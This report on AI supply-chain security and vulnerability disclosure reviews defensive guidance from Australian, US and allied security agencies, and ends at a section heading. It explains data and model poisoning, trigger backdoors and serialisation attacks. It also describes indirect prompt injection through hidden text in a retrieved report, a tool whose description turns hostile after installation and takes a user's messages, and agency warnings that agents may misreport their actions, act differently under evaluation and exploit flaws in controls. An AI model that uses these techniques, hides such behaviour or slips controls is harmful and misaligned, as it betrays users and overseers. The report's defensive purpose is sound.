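# Vulnerability disclosure and supply-chain security for AI systems as a national-security concern

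## The parts of an AI system, the ways they fail, and who is told

The AI supply chain is everything that goes into an AI system or that it depends on: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Supply-chain security means keeping those parts free of tampering and dangerous faults. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a fault to the people who can repair it, and telling everyone else later. Engineers have done both for ordinary software for decades. Security agencies have extended them to AI because ministries, armed forces and power companies now run AI systems whose parts come from firms, volunteers and laboratories they have never dealt with.

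A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to make a system break its security rules. The term "AI flaw" is broader and covers any condition that lets an AI system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not an attacker is involved. For example, a model that invents a map reference when nobody is trying to make it do so may have a flaw but no vulnerability.

### One system and its six components

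Suppose a defence ministry buys an assistant that searches its documents. An analyst types a question, search software picks out the passages that look relevant, and a language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to continue text) uses the question and passages to write an answer. The vendor started with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, and trained it a little further on examples of good answers about military documents. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model does.

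The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) wrote guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries. The centre is part of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. The guidance divides the chain into the six components named above. The ministry's assistant has all six, and an outsider could interfere with any of them.

A model's weights are a product of its training data, so an attacker can make the model misbehave by altering that data, which is called data poisoning. Here, an outsider could poison the web text that the model's original developer gathered or the example answers that the vendor bought for the extra training. Doctored examples might teach the assistant to reply that no documents exist whenever a question names a certain shipyard. Cruder poisoning makes the model worse overall. The Australian guidance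 warns that the size and complexity of the datasets make either kind hard to spot, especially when the data was already bad at its source. Careless collection can also produce a biased or inaccurate model, even without an attacker.

The vendor receives the model as a file. Saving a model means converting it from the computer's memory into a string of bytes, which programmers call serialisation. Some file formats store instructions for rebuilding the model alongside its numbers, and the computer runs those instructions when it loads the file. In a serialisation attack, someone adds malicious instructions, which run on the vendor's machine as soon as an engineer loads the file. Formats that store only numbers prevent this attack. Malware can also be split up and hidden among the model's weights, where antivirus programs may not look, until another program reassembles it.

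An attacker may change the model's weights directly instead of adding code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls this model poisoning. It can degrade the whole model, skew its output for one kind of input, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Poisoned training data can also plant a backdoor. A backdoor would suit a spy because the assistant would behave normally in the ministry's acceptance tests and leave out certain documents only when a question contained the attacker's phrase.

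Besides the model, an AI system contains a good deal of ordinary software, including the framework that runs the model, a library that reads PDF files, the search engine, and the packages each of these depends on. An outsider can publish a malicious package whose name differs by one letter from that of a popular package, then wait for an engineer to mistype the popular name. Genuine packages also carry risks, since several major AI frameworks and libraries have had critical flaws that could let an attacker steal access tokens or run code on the machine remotely.

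The assistant's infrastructure is the servers, storage and networks it runs on. Most of the risks here are those of any computer system, but this one holds more in one place, because a search assistant is more useful the more documents it can reach. An intruder who gets into its storage finds documents together that used to be scattered across departments. New protocols for direct communication between machines also make firewalls somewhat more complex to manage.

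The hardware in an AI system is mainly graphics processors and other specialised chips. These need drivers, which let the operating system control a device, and firmware, the software inside the device. Both add openings for attack that a conventional server may lack. A driver that has been tampered with could give an outsider control at a level where the ministry's security tools detect little.

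The vendor may also rely on third-party services, renting computing from a cloud company and sending scanned pages to another firm that turns them into text. An intruder in either firm may be able to reach the ministry, and so may another cloud customer who shares the same machines. Contracts can make this worse if they don't specify who is responsible for monitoring what.

### Learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing

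The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, defines AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". General Paul Nakasone, then its director, gave this definition in September 2023 when he announced the agency's AI Security Center. An NSA study had found that adversaries were moving quickly to exploit vulnerabilities in American and allied AI systems, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the web page of the same centre under its new name, repeats the phrase and lists what needs protecting (training data, models, abilities and lifecycles) and from what (digital attacks, thefts and damage).

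An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order changed no statute, and for now the new term has the same meaning as the old (Arnold & Porter, a law firm, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). The AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and standards, also changed its name, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "AI" below stands for both terms.

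The common attacks fit the NSA's three verbs fairly well, though the NSA does not pair them itself. A system learns the wrong thing when somebody poisons its data or its weights. In the ministry's case, the harm would be in the assistant before delivery and would remain until someone noticed it and retrained or replaced the model.

A sound model can still do the wrong thing if an attacker gives it the right input. In evasion, the older form of this attack, the attacker shapes an input so that a machine-learning filter misjudges it, such as a spam message that passes for ordinary mail, and changes the method when the defenders catch up. Prompt injection affects language models and uses text in the input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. The ministry's assistant receives its standing instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved passages as one run of text, with no firm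 barrier between what it should obey and what it should only read. A contractor bidding for work could add a line to a report, in white letters on a white page, telling the assistant to omit every rival's bid. When a search later retrieves that report, the model may comply. This is called indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives inside material that the system retrieves. The contractor only has to get a document into the files and needs no access to the vendor, the model or the ministry's network.

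A model can reveal the wrong thing through its answers. An attacker can use membership inference to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, model inversion to learn something about the data in general, and training data extraction to recover the content itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that the model does not need access to the original data during the attack, because traces of it remain from training. If the vendor had used real classified reports as its example answers, anyone able to question the assistant might recover parts of them. In model extraction, an attacker copies the model itself by asking it many questions and training another model on its replies. An attacker who gets access to the weights file can steal the model directly. Nakasone was also referring to such theft when he spoke of keeping foreign actors from stealing American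 AI.

This sorting is imprecise, because some attacks fit more than one category. A system learns a backdoor in training and acts on it later, and an injected instruction can make a model reveal a secret. A serialisation attack hardly fits the three verbs, since the model may learn, do and reveal nothing wrong while the code that came with it takes over the server. It belongs under the NSA's broader words about digital attacks.

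These attacks also require different repairs. A library's maintainers can correct a faulty line of code and release a new version. A poisoned model has no single faulty weight to correct, and a model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads does not come from a mistake in any one line of code.

### From a private report to a public record

Even the simplest case, a fault in ordinary software, takes some organising to repair. If a university researcher discovers how to build a PDF file that makes the library in the ministry's assistant run hidden code, publishing at once would alert attackers along with everyone else, but keeping quiet would leave users exposed to the next person who finds it. Coordinated disclosure is the working compromise. She reports the vulnerability privately to those who can fix it, and the details become public once a fix or an agreed date arrives. CERT/CC's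 *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has long handled such reports, describes the process as gathering information from finders, sharing it among those with a stake in it, and then disclosing both the vulnerability and the remedy.

The researcher reports the fault to the people who maintain the library, if possible. This is often difficult because the maintainers may not answer, or the researcher may suspect that many products contain the same code without knowing which. In such cases CERT/CC will act as go-between, and it may test the fault independently when a researcher and a vendor disagree about whether it is real or how serious it is. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure, also coordinates disclosure for the US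 government. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA collects vulnerabilities from its own analysis, public sources and direct reports. It prefers to receive direct reports through VINCE, an online platform that Carnegie Mellon hosts. A researcher may report anonymously but then cannot take part in the discussion of the case.

The next step is validation, in which someone judges whether the vulnerability exists and whether it is new. A team at Idaho National Laboratory supports CISA in this work. Its leader, Bean (2026), explains in *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* that analysts search existing CVE records, old cases and earlier publications, open a case if they find no match, and put the researcher in touch with the vendor.

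The vendor then works out the technical cause, while CISA follows its progress, and prepares a patch or, if it cannot, advice on how to limit the damage. CISA may also try to allow time before publication for users to obtain, test and install the patch. In an AI supply chain that time can be used up quickly, because a corrected PDF library does not help the ministry until the assistant's vendor has built it into a new version, tested that version and delivered it, possibly to a network with no internet connection.

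The vulnerability usually receives a number before it is published. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known vulnerability one identifier, made up of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. The public entry, called the CVE record, briefly describes the vulnerability and the products it affects, and points to further information. The identifier's main use is to let people confirm that reports from different laboratories, scanning tools and ministries concern the same vulnerability.

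The CVE programme authorises numbering authorities (CNAs) to assign CVE numbers, each within an agreed scope. A software company typically covers its own products, while other CNAs cover products whose makers have no CNA of their own. Organisations called Roots, including CISA, recruit and oversee the CNAs. A CNA can reserve a number while the case is still private and fill in the record on the day of disclosure.

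CISA aims to publish together with the vendor and the researcher on the day a vulnerability is disclosed, so that administrators get the warning and the remedy at the same time. It may change the date if attackers are already using the vulnerability, if someone has leaked it, or if critical infrastructure or national security is at stake. If a vendor does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after it first tried to make contact, even if there is no patch. This rule gives vendors a reason to respond, but it sometimes means that attackers learn of a vulnerability before users can fix it.

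NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) takes in published CVE records. Its staff analyse some of them and add a severity score from 0 to 10, a category for the type of weakness, and a machine-readable list of the affected product versions. A tool can then compare the software on the ministry's servers with that list and raise an alarm if it finds a match. These systems developed around products with makers and version numbers, and researchers and vendors still dispute how far flaws in a model's behaviour fit into them.

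### Why governments take an interest

The PDF library in the ministry's assistant may also be part of a hospital's records system and a grid operator's maintenance software. A vulnerability in the library then affects all three, and an attacker needs to find it only once, while defenders have to find every copy of the library. CISA's disclosure work alone spans 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. Popular open-weight models spread in a similar way. Vendors who build on the same model may all inherit its flaws, and their customers may not know that their products share it.

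Models from outside suppliers are also moving into classified work. The NSA (2024) addressed the first guidance from its AI Security Center to owners of national security systems and defence companies that would be running AI designed and developed by others. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on adopting AI across national security work. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it leaves commanders and agency heads accountable for how their organisations use AI. That accountability requires some way to check what a supplier has delivered. NIST's centre, which makes voluntary agreements with AI companies and tests their models, provides part of this. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing before and after release and support work in classified environments.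 The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Much of that testing measures what a model can do, for example in cyber attacks, rather than whether someone has tampered with it.

The centre's remit does extend to tampering. NIST tasks it with assessing adversaries' AI systems for vulnerabilities and foreign influence, "including the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". An intelligence service with hidden access to the ministry's assistant could learn what analysts were asking about, which is sometimes more valuable than the documents, or could hide information from them. The NSA goes further and says it knows adversaries are using and testing tools against AI systems. It gives no example, so outsiders have to rely on the agency's word.

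The agencies that issue these warnings have conflicting interests. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on securing AI, is part of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. The NSA and the Australian Signals Directorate also defend their own country's networks while collecting foreign intelligence. A researcher who reports a vulnerability in a widely used library to a government is therefore giving it to an institution that has reason both to get it fixed and to use it for spying.

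## What the security agencies advise

The Australian Cyber Security Centre first published its supply-chain guidance on 16 October 2025 and reissued it on 5 March 2026 with seven partners: the NSA and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The oldest of several related documents, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, dates from April 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. Newer ones cover training data (May 2025), AI agents and the protocol that connects models to tools (both May 2026), and incidents during training and testing (October 2026).

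Each recommendation in these documents implies that a risk is real and that the proposed measure reduces it. The agencies give evidence for only some of these claims.

The March revision kept the structure of the original. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which lists the changes, gives the main additions as advice on revising risk management, quarantining and testing outside data, and testing a model's performance. The agencies also tightened their advice to organisations adopting an AI product, a change missing from the list. In October, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) told these organisations to identify their suppliers and consider how new features affected their risks. The March version also tells them to require and maintain bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of components, for both the AI system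 and its software.

### Ten questions for a supplier

The agencies attach a key question to each risk they describe. The questions are for organisations that outsource everything as well as those that build their own systems. A defence ministry that bought a document assistant, for example, would put most of the questions to the vendor, which would have to pass some on to its own suppliers.

Where possible, the guidance also gives each risk a code from NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, a catalogue of attacks on systems that learn from data. A buyer and a tester can use the codes to confirm that they mean the same attack, but the codes don't show how likely it is. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, publishes a second catalogue, ATLAS, which describes the techniques attackers use against AI. The agencies map their whole guidance to a single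 ATLAS entry, "AI Supply Chain Compromise", which is too broad to distinguish one risk from another.

| Part of the system | What the buyer should ask | Main advice | NIST code (NISTAML) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: quality | Where does the training data come from, and what keeps it accurate and unbiased? | A documented method of collection | None (no deliberate attack) |
| Data: poisoning | What shows that nobody has tampered with it? | Trusted sources, quarantine, testing | .012, .013, .021, .023, .024 |
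| Data: exposure | What limits the damage if training data leaks? | Remove or disguise sensitive content | .031 to .034, .037, .038 |
| Model: saved file | What shows that the file is safe to load? | Formats that cannot run code | Part of .05 |
| Model: poisoning | What shows that nobody has altered the model? | Trusted sources, testing, a register of approved versions | .011, .026, .051 |
| Model: hidden malware | What shows that the weights conceal no code? | Scanning, pruning, further training | Part of .05 |
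| Model: evasion | How does the model cope with unusual inputs? | Training on hostile examples | .022, .025 |
| Software | Do libraries and other dependencies bring in vulnerabilities? | Integrity checks, malware scans, patches | None given |
| Infrastructure and hardware | What keeps the openings for attack few? | Signed drivers and firmware, separate networks | None given |
| Third-party services | What protects the buyer from another firm's poor security? | Vetting, monitoring, contract terms | None given |

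The guidance lists its mitigations by component, so the match between one risk and one piece of advice is approximate.

For data, the agencies think prevention often works better than detection. They advise vendors that buy example answers to keep them on isolated machines, test them automatically for malicious content and poisoning, and move them to their own systems only if they pass. This is sound practice against malware, but it is less clear what a test for poisoning would look for, since the agencies themselves consider poisoning hard to spot. Checksums and signatures show only that data has not changed since its publisher released it, so they do not help if the publisher's copy was already poisoned.

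Ensemble methods can help a vendor detect poisoned data without having to recognise it by inspection. The vendor trains several models on different datasets, or on different parts of one, and compares their answers. If one dataset had caused its model to deny that documents exist about a certain shipyard, its answers about the shipyard would differ from those of the other models. The difference would appear only if someone asked about the shipyard, and the vendor has to pay for several rounds of training. The agencies concede that the method may not be practical for lower-risk systems.

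The agencies advise vendors to limit what a model can leak by removing unneeded data and disguising the rest. One technique is differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise so that nobody can learn much about any single record. Another is to train on invented reports that keep the important features of the real ones. However, the agencies prefer real data elsewhere in the same guidance, because generated data can introduce bias. A vendor with classified reports therefore has to give up some quality for secrecy. Neither technique prevents an extraction attack, but both reduce what the attacker can get from one.

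The agencies' firmest advice on models is to use file formats that store only numbers, which they say rarely have significant downsides. This measure works even if nobody spots an attack, but it does not cover everything that comes with a model. An attacker can also put code in an installation script or in the program that prepares the model's inputs.

Advice on poisoned models depends much more on detection. The agencies advise buyers to test a model on arrival and at intervals afterwards, and to protect the reference data they compare it with, because poisoned reference data would make the comparison worthless. These tests should reveal a general decline in performance but are much less likely to reveal a backdoor, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger probably won't include it. Further training and pruning (removing some of a model's weights) can break up hidden malware and weaken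 some kinds of poisoning, but they often reduce performance.

The agencies also suggest choosing models that report their own reasoning, arguing that greater transparency makes poisoning easier to identify. But two months later, some of the same agencies warned in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that AI systems may misrepresent their actions and may behave differently under evaluation. If so, a model's account of itself is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with it, and good test results are also less reliable than they appear.

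For software, hardware and services, the agencies mostly recommend practices that readers should already be following. The ministry should check that software matches what its publisher released, scan it, patch it and give it as few permissions as possible. It should accept only drivers and firmware with a valid signature and use verified boot, which checks a machine's software at startup. Its contracts with outside service providers should state who may audit whom and whether the provider may train on the ministry's documents.

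The agencies advise treating AI chips like any other technology, despite warning about the chips' drivers and firmware. This approach makes sense for a flawed PDF library, which needs the same patch whether or not a language model uses it. It is less satisfactory for the chips, because a buyer learns that the risk is greater than with a normal server but gets no advice specific to it.

### Data from the open web and data that drifts

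The vendor of the ministry's assistant did not gather the text used to train its underlying model. *AI Data Security* covers this earlier part of the supply chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre published it in May 2025 with the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the British and New Zealand cyber security centres. The agencies describe two ways to poison data before anyone downloads it.

Split-view poisoning is possible because some large datasets are lists of web addresses. The curator looked at the images or text when compiling the list, but some of the domains have since expired. An attacker can buy an expired domain and put new content at the old address, so later users download something the curator never saw. The agencies estimate that buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively costs roughly $1,000 for many datasets and as little as $60 for some. They advise curators to publish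 a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, for every item, and users to discard any download that does not match its hash.

Frontrunning poisoning works on sites that take snapshots at known times. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its content twice a month, and an attacker can edit pages just before the copy so that volunteers have no time to undo the changes. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest copying pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them. Both remedies rely on a reviewer who can recognise a bad edit, and the agencies admit that a subtle change may look valid to a person but still affect what a model learns.

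Text crawled from the whole web has no curator and no original version to fingerprint. A developer could instead accept a claim only if it appears on many unrelated sites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. Organisations that lack the resources for proper checks should avoid such data until infrastructure exists for establishing trust in it.

The ministry can follow little of this advice itself, because the developer of the original model made these choices long before the sale. The agencies therefore advise buyers to seek assurances from the developer and to consider requiring a formal certificate that its systems are free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a developer could sign it in good faith and still have missed poisoned data. The agencies say they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale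 data, and call the work "a best-effort endeavor".

The sheet's other main subject is data drift, in which a working system's inputs gradually diverge from its training data. A system that flags suspicious logins may start raising false alarms after two departments merge, because staff now open files they never used to. Drift is normal, and the remedy is monitoring and retraining. The agencies' rule of thumb is that slow changes suggest drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest an attempt to compromise the model.

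The rule can mistake drift for an attack or miss a real attack. One of the agencies' examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change the inputs suddenly without an attacker. A patient attacker could poison retraining data a little at a time, and a backdoor might produce no visible change until somebody used it.

### Agents and the tools they call

An AI agent is a system in which a model plans and takes actions through other software, without a person directing every step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the Australian centre, CISA, the NSA and the Canadian, British and New Zealand centres, illustrates how agents change the risk from a weak supplier. In one scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains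 the agent's permissions. The attacker can then rewrite contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

The harm a bad component can cause depends heavily on what the agent is allowed to do. The agencies advise giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, keeping a list of approved tools and versions, and requiring a person's consent before any action with serious consequences. The system's designers, not the agent, should decide when consent is necessary. An attacker may also publish a malicious tool under a name close to that of a legitimate one, much as attackers do with software packages. A newer problem is that agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, and choose persuasively described tools more often, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a standard description format without persuasive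 language.

The agencies' bluntest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Yet they open the same document by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. A ministry that already uses an agent for higher-risk or sensitive work must decide for itself whether to withdraw it or rely on the other safeguards.

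Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common message format that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. The model turns a request into a structured message, and a client program sends it to a server, which runs the matching tool and returns the result. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security sheet released on 20 May, the NSA argues that the protocol spread faster than its security developed. Logging in is optional, and many implementations leave it out. Users often approve a server once, and its operator can then change what the server does without asking them again.

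The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an AI system to a legitimate server for the messaging application WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server gave its tool a harmless description at installation, then switched to a hostile one after the tool's second use. The new description manipulated the AI system into handing over the user's messages. Inspecting the tool on delivery would have found nothing wrong, which is a problem for any advice that relies on vetting suppliers at purchase.

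The NSA recommends running servers locally when they handle private data, confining each tool to the resources it needs, and treating all tool output as untrusted. It also tells organisations to keep an inventory of their servers and tools and to follow CVE records and vendors' notices about them. Users should prefer maintained projects, because the developers of many popular servers have stopped supporting them.

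The NSA presents its cases as real-world security issues, but they are based largely on work by security firms, including HiddenLayer, Invariant Labs and Oligo, and on academic papers. The sheet names no victim. One case is a confirmed vulnerability, CVE-2025-49596, in a program for testing such servers, and its developers fixed it in version 0.14.1. The cases are good evidence that these attacks work, but much less informative about how often adversaries have used them.

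The two sheets of May 2026 also differ in emphasis on whether AI needs its own kind of security. In the agents guidance, the agencies say that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and that organisations should protect them within their existing security programmes. In the protocol sheet, the NSA accepts that the old principles remain necessary but says that agents bring risks established defences do not adequately address. An organisation can act on both by leaving permissions and patching to the staff who already handle them and adding new tests for how tools and models affect one another.

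Those tests will need better catalogues of attacks. The agencies recommend working out how an attacker might proceed by using ATLAS and the lists of common software risks published by the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community. But they warn in the same guidance that ATLAS and an OWASP list for language models may miss attacks unique to agents.

### Preparing for and reporting incidents

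On 16 October 2026 NIST's AI centre, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies exclude actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, because they treat those actions as instructed.

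Suppose the ministry's assistant copies files to an outside server during testing. This is a conventional cybersecurity incident if a supplier planted a backdoor that caused it, and a control incident if the assistant did it with no such prompting. The people watching the test would see the same thing in both cases and might need a long investigation to tell them apart.

Operators should limit an agent's access, use computing environments only once where possible, and send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the controls. For organizational preparations, the National Law Review lists drills, a severity scale, channels for outsiders to report problems, and independent auditors. Training or testing should start only after senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

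The agencies advise organisations to first meet any legal duties, including duties to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. Organisations should then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to NIST's centre and the NSA, and to the public where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A backdoor from a supplier falls outside the agencies' definition, so the voluntary scheme does not clearly cover it.

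To fill some of this gap, NIST plans to revise its general guide to incident response and write related guidance on incidents involving training data, models, agents and the AI supply chain, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports. The plans follow a May 2026 workshop where more than 400 participants discussed why familiar methods fall short. Two of the reasons, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, are that cutting off one machine may not stop an agent that can reach many connected services, and that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because the same system can give different outputs under similar conditions.

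### The evidence behind the case studies

The supply-chain guidance includes short case studies to show that the risks it describes are real. In the most alarming one, the agencies write that adversaries "are already poisoning AI training data" and cite earlier joint reporting on data security as confirmation. From the wording, that reporting appears to be *AI Data Security*, the joint sheet from May 2025.

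That sheet does not support so strong a claim. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners write, in general terms, that malicious actors use data poisoning to corrupt the learning process. They name no attacker, poisoned dataset or victim. Around that passage they cite a broad survey of large AI models, NIST's taxonomy and a study by the US Department of Homeland Security. Their figures on split-view and frontrunning poisoning come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, a 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues about what an attacker could do. In the sheet, the agencies call these techniques "viable threats".

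Several of the agencies belong to intelligence services, so they may know of real cases that they cannot publish. The public document they appear to rely on confirms that poisoning is feasible and cheap, but asserts only in general terms that anyone is doing it. The same case study adds that 2025 research found several organisations to be victims of poisoning, but it does not name the research or say how the victims knew.

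In October 2025, a case study on leaks in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) cited survey results showing that around 65% of organisations had been affected by an AI-related data leak and 13% had reported breaches of their AI systems. The March edition replaced these figures with "the majority" and "several organisations", which are harder to check. The agencies may have had good reason to distrust the numbers, since survey results can depend heavily on who responds. But without them, readers cannot see that direct breaches were far less common than leaks. Neither figure shows how many incidents began with a supplier.

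Two other case studies are more specific. In one, people continued to upload malicious model files to popular sharing sites, and security checks did not flag them. In the other, attackers compromised an AI library in 2024, and users who then installed it also installed software that mined cryptocurrency. Outsiders can look for the files and examine the library, so these claims are easier to test than the one about poisoning.

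### What buyers must decide and what binds them

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners leave organisations to decide which measures matter most, based on their own risk assessments. One ranking could hardly suit hospitals, armies and software firms alike, but the measures differ greatly in the resources they require and in how much they achieve. Refusing unsafe file formats takes little effort and removes a whole type of attack, while an ensemble needs several rounds of training and may still miss a backdoor. The agencies briefly mention some of these differences in effort but don't recommend which measures to take first. A small contractor with one security engineer would need that advice more than a large ministry would.

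Products now exist to scan AI models for hidden code and to simulate attacks on them, but the agencies say that the effectiveness of these tools "can be hard to verify" and tell users to assess them for themselves. Few users can do this, because measuring how often a scanner misses a backdoor requires models with known backdoors and people who can run a fair trial.

None of these documents creates a legal duty by itself. When it released *AI Data Security* with its partners, the NSA (2025) said that defence organisations and contractors "are encouraged to adopt" the document's practices. For the October 2026 practices, the NSA (2026) used the stronger phrase "strongly encourage" and addressed every organisation that uses AI, although the practices are mainly for those that train and test advanced agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the October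 practices as voluntary. The duties to report incidents to CISA come from existing law and apply only to the organisations that law covers.

The March guidance tells buyers to make sure that their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, report and deal with vulnerabilities as soon as they discover them. If the ministry writes this advice into its contract, the vendor must comply or risk a claim for breach. The vendor then needs similar terms with the firms it buys from, and it may have no contract with the volunteers who maintain its PDF library. Participants in NIST's workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov.

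A notice beside Jamison's *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for re-establishing the Committee on National Security Systems. The committee sets security policy for America's most sensitive networks, so it could make parts of the advice compulsory for the agencies that run them.

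## What hashes, signatures and bills of materials can show

A buyer that cannot inspect a model's weights can still ask the supplier for a hash, a signature and a list of components. All three are much easier to check than the model's behaviour, but none of them is enough to determine whether the model is safe.

### Fetching a model by name and by hash

Dataset curators can publish a cryptographic hash of each item, a fingerprint whose length is the same however large the file is. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 hexadecimal characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one weight in a model would change its hash just as thoroughly, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

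A digital signature links a file's hash to a publisher. The publisher keeps a secret number, the private key, and gives out a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file and was made with the publisher's private key.

Suppose the vendor of the ministry's assistant downloads its open-weight model from a public site on 1 March, tests it and records its hash. The vendor's servers download the model again each time the assistant is installed for a new customer. If they fetch it by name, they get whatever file now has that name. If they fetch it by hash, they compare the new file's hash with the one from 1 March and stop if the two differ.

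An intruder could get into the publisher's systems before or after the publisher signs the model. The results for the vendor are very different:

| What the intruder does | Fetch by name | Hash recorded on 1 March | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters the model in February, before the publisher signs it | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Replaces the file in April, without the private key | Passes | Fails | Fails |
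| Replaces the file in April and signs it with a stolen key | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The vendor has to get the hash from somewhere the intruder cannot reach. A hash posted beside the download gives little protection, because an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash as well. The vendor's own record is safer, but it cannot verify an update, because even a genuine new version of the model has a new hash. For updates, the vendor must rely on the signature or test the model again.

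In the February case, every check passes on a sabotaged model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre concedes that hashes and signatures have this limit. A match shows that the vendor has the file the publisher released, but it is not evidence about the training data or who had access to the weights before release.

### Signing something as large as a model

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, settings and sometimes programs that prepare its inputs. A publisher can hash each file, put the hashes in a list and sign the list. If the list leaves out the programs, an attacker can add malicious code to them without invalidating the signature.

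Publishers also have to protect their private keys. Sigstore, a signing framework originally built for software, ties each signature to an online identity that the signer proves by logging in. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, explains that Sigstore also records each signature in a public log. An intruder who takes over the login can still sign a bad model, as in the table's last row, but if someone monitors the log, the publisher may notice a signature it never made.

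Large models often exceed 100 gigabytes, and hashing them on ordinary processors can create serious bottlenecks in busy systems, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). The delay hardly matters to a ministry that checks a model once on delivery, but it matters to an operator that wants to check every copy on every server. Graphics processors are faster, but the operator then needs some assurance that nobody has interfered with the calculation there. The paper proposes using evidence from the hardware to provide that assurance.

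Datasets are even harder to hash because some, unlike a published collection of images, have no final version. Staff may add to a shared folder every day, for example. The vendor can hash a dated copy of the folder to at least record what the model was trained on.

### Why it is hard to rebuild a model

A buyer could in principle detect the February intruder's tampering by making the model again. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a reproducible build as one where developers release a product's components with instructions for assembling them, and the user follows the instructions and checks the result with a checksum. If the PDF library's build is designed to be repeatable, an engineer who compiles its source code can get exactly the file that the publisher released. A file that someone altered after compilation would not match, even if it had a valid signature.

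This is much harder with a trained model. The buyer would need the training data, which many developers keep secret, and, for a large model, computing power that few organisations have. Training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A developer can record the settings that fix these choices, but rounding is harder to control.

When a computer adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the usual 64-bit arithmetic, it gets 0.6000000000000001 if it adds the first two first, and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. Graphics processors divide long sums among many small units, and the order of addition can vary from one run to the next. The rounding differences carry over into later training steps. Two runs on the same data, without any tampering, can therefore produce models that behave much alike but have different weights and completely different hashes. A buyer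 who found that the hashes didn't match could not tell whether rounding or sabotage was the cause.

Developers can force a fixed order of addition, though this often slows training. The ministry's vendor might manage this for its own short round of extra training, because it has the example answers and needs far less computing, but it could not do so for the original model.

Other tools record training as it happens, so that nobody has to repeat it. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes several. AIBoMGen writes and signs a list of the datasets, the computing environment and their hashes during training. AICert uses hardware security features to tie the training settings and dataset hashes to the finished model. Records like these could expose an intruder who swapped the model between training and signing, but they would not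 expose poisoned data, because the tool would hash a poisoned dataset like any other.

### What an AI bill of materials lists

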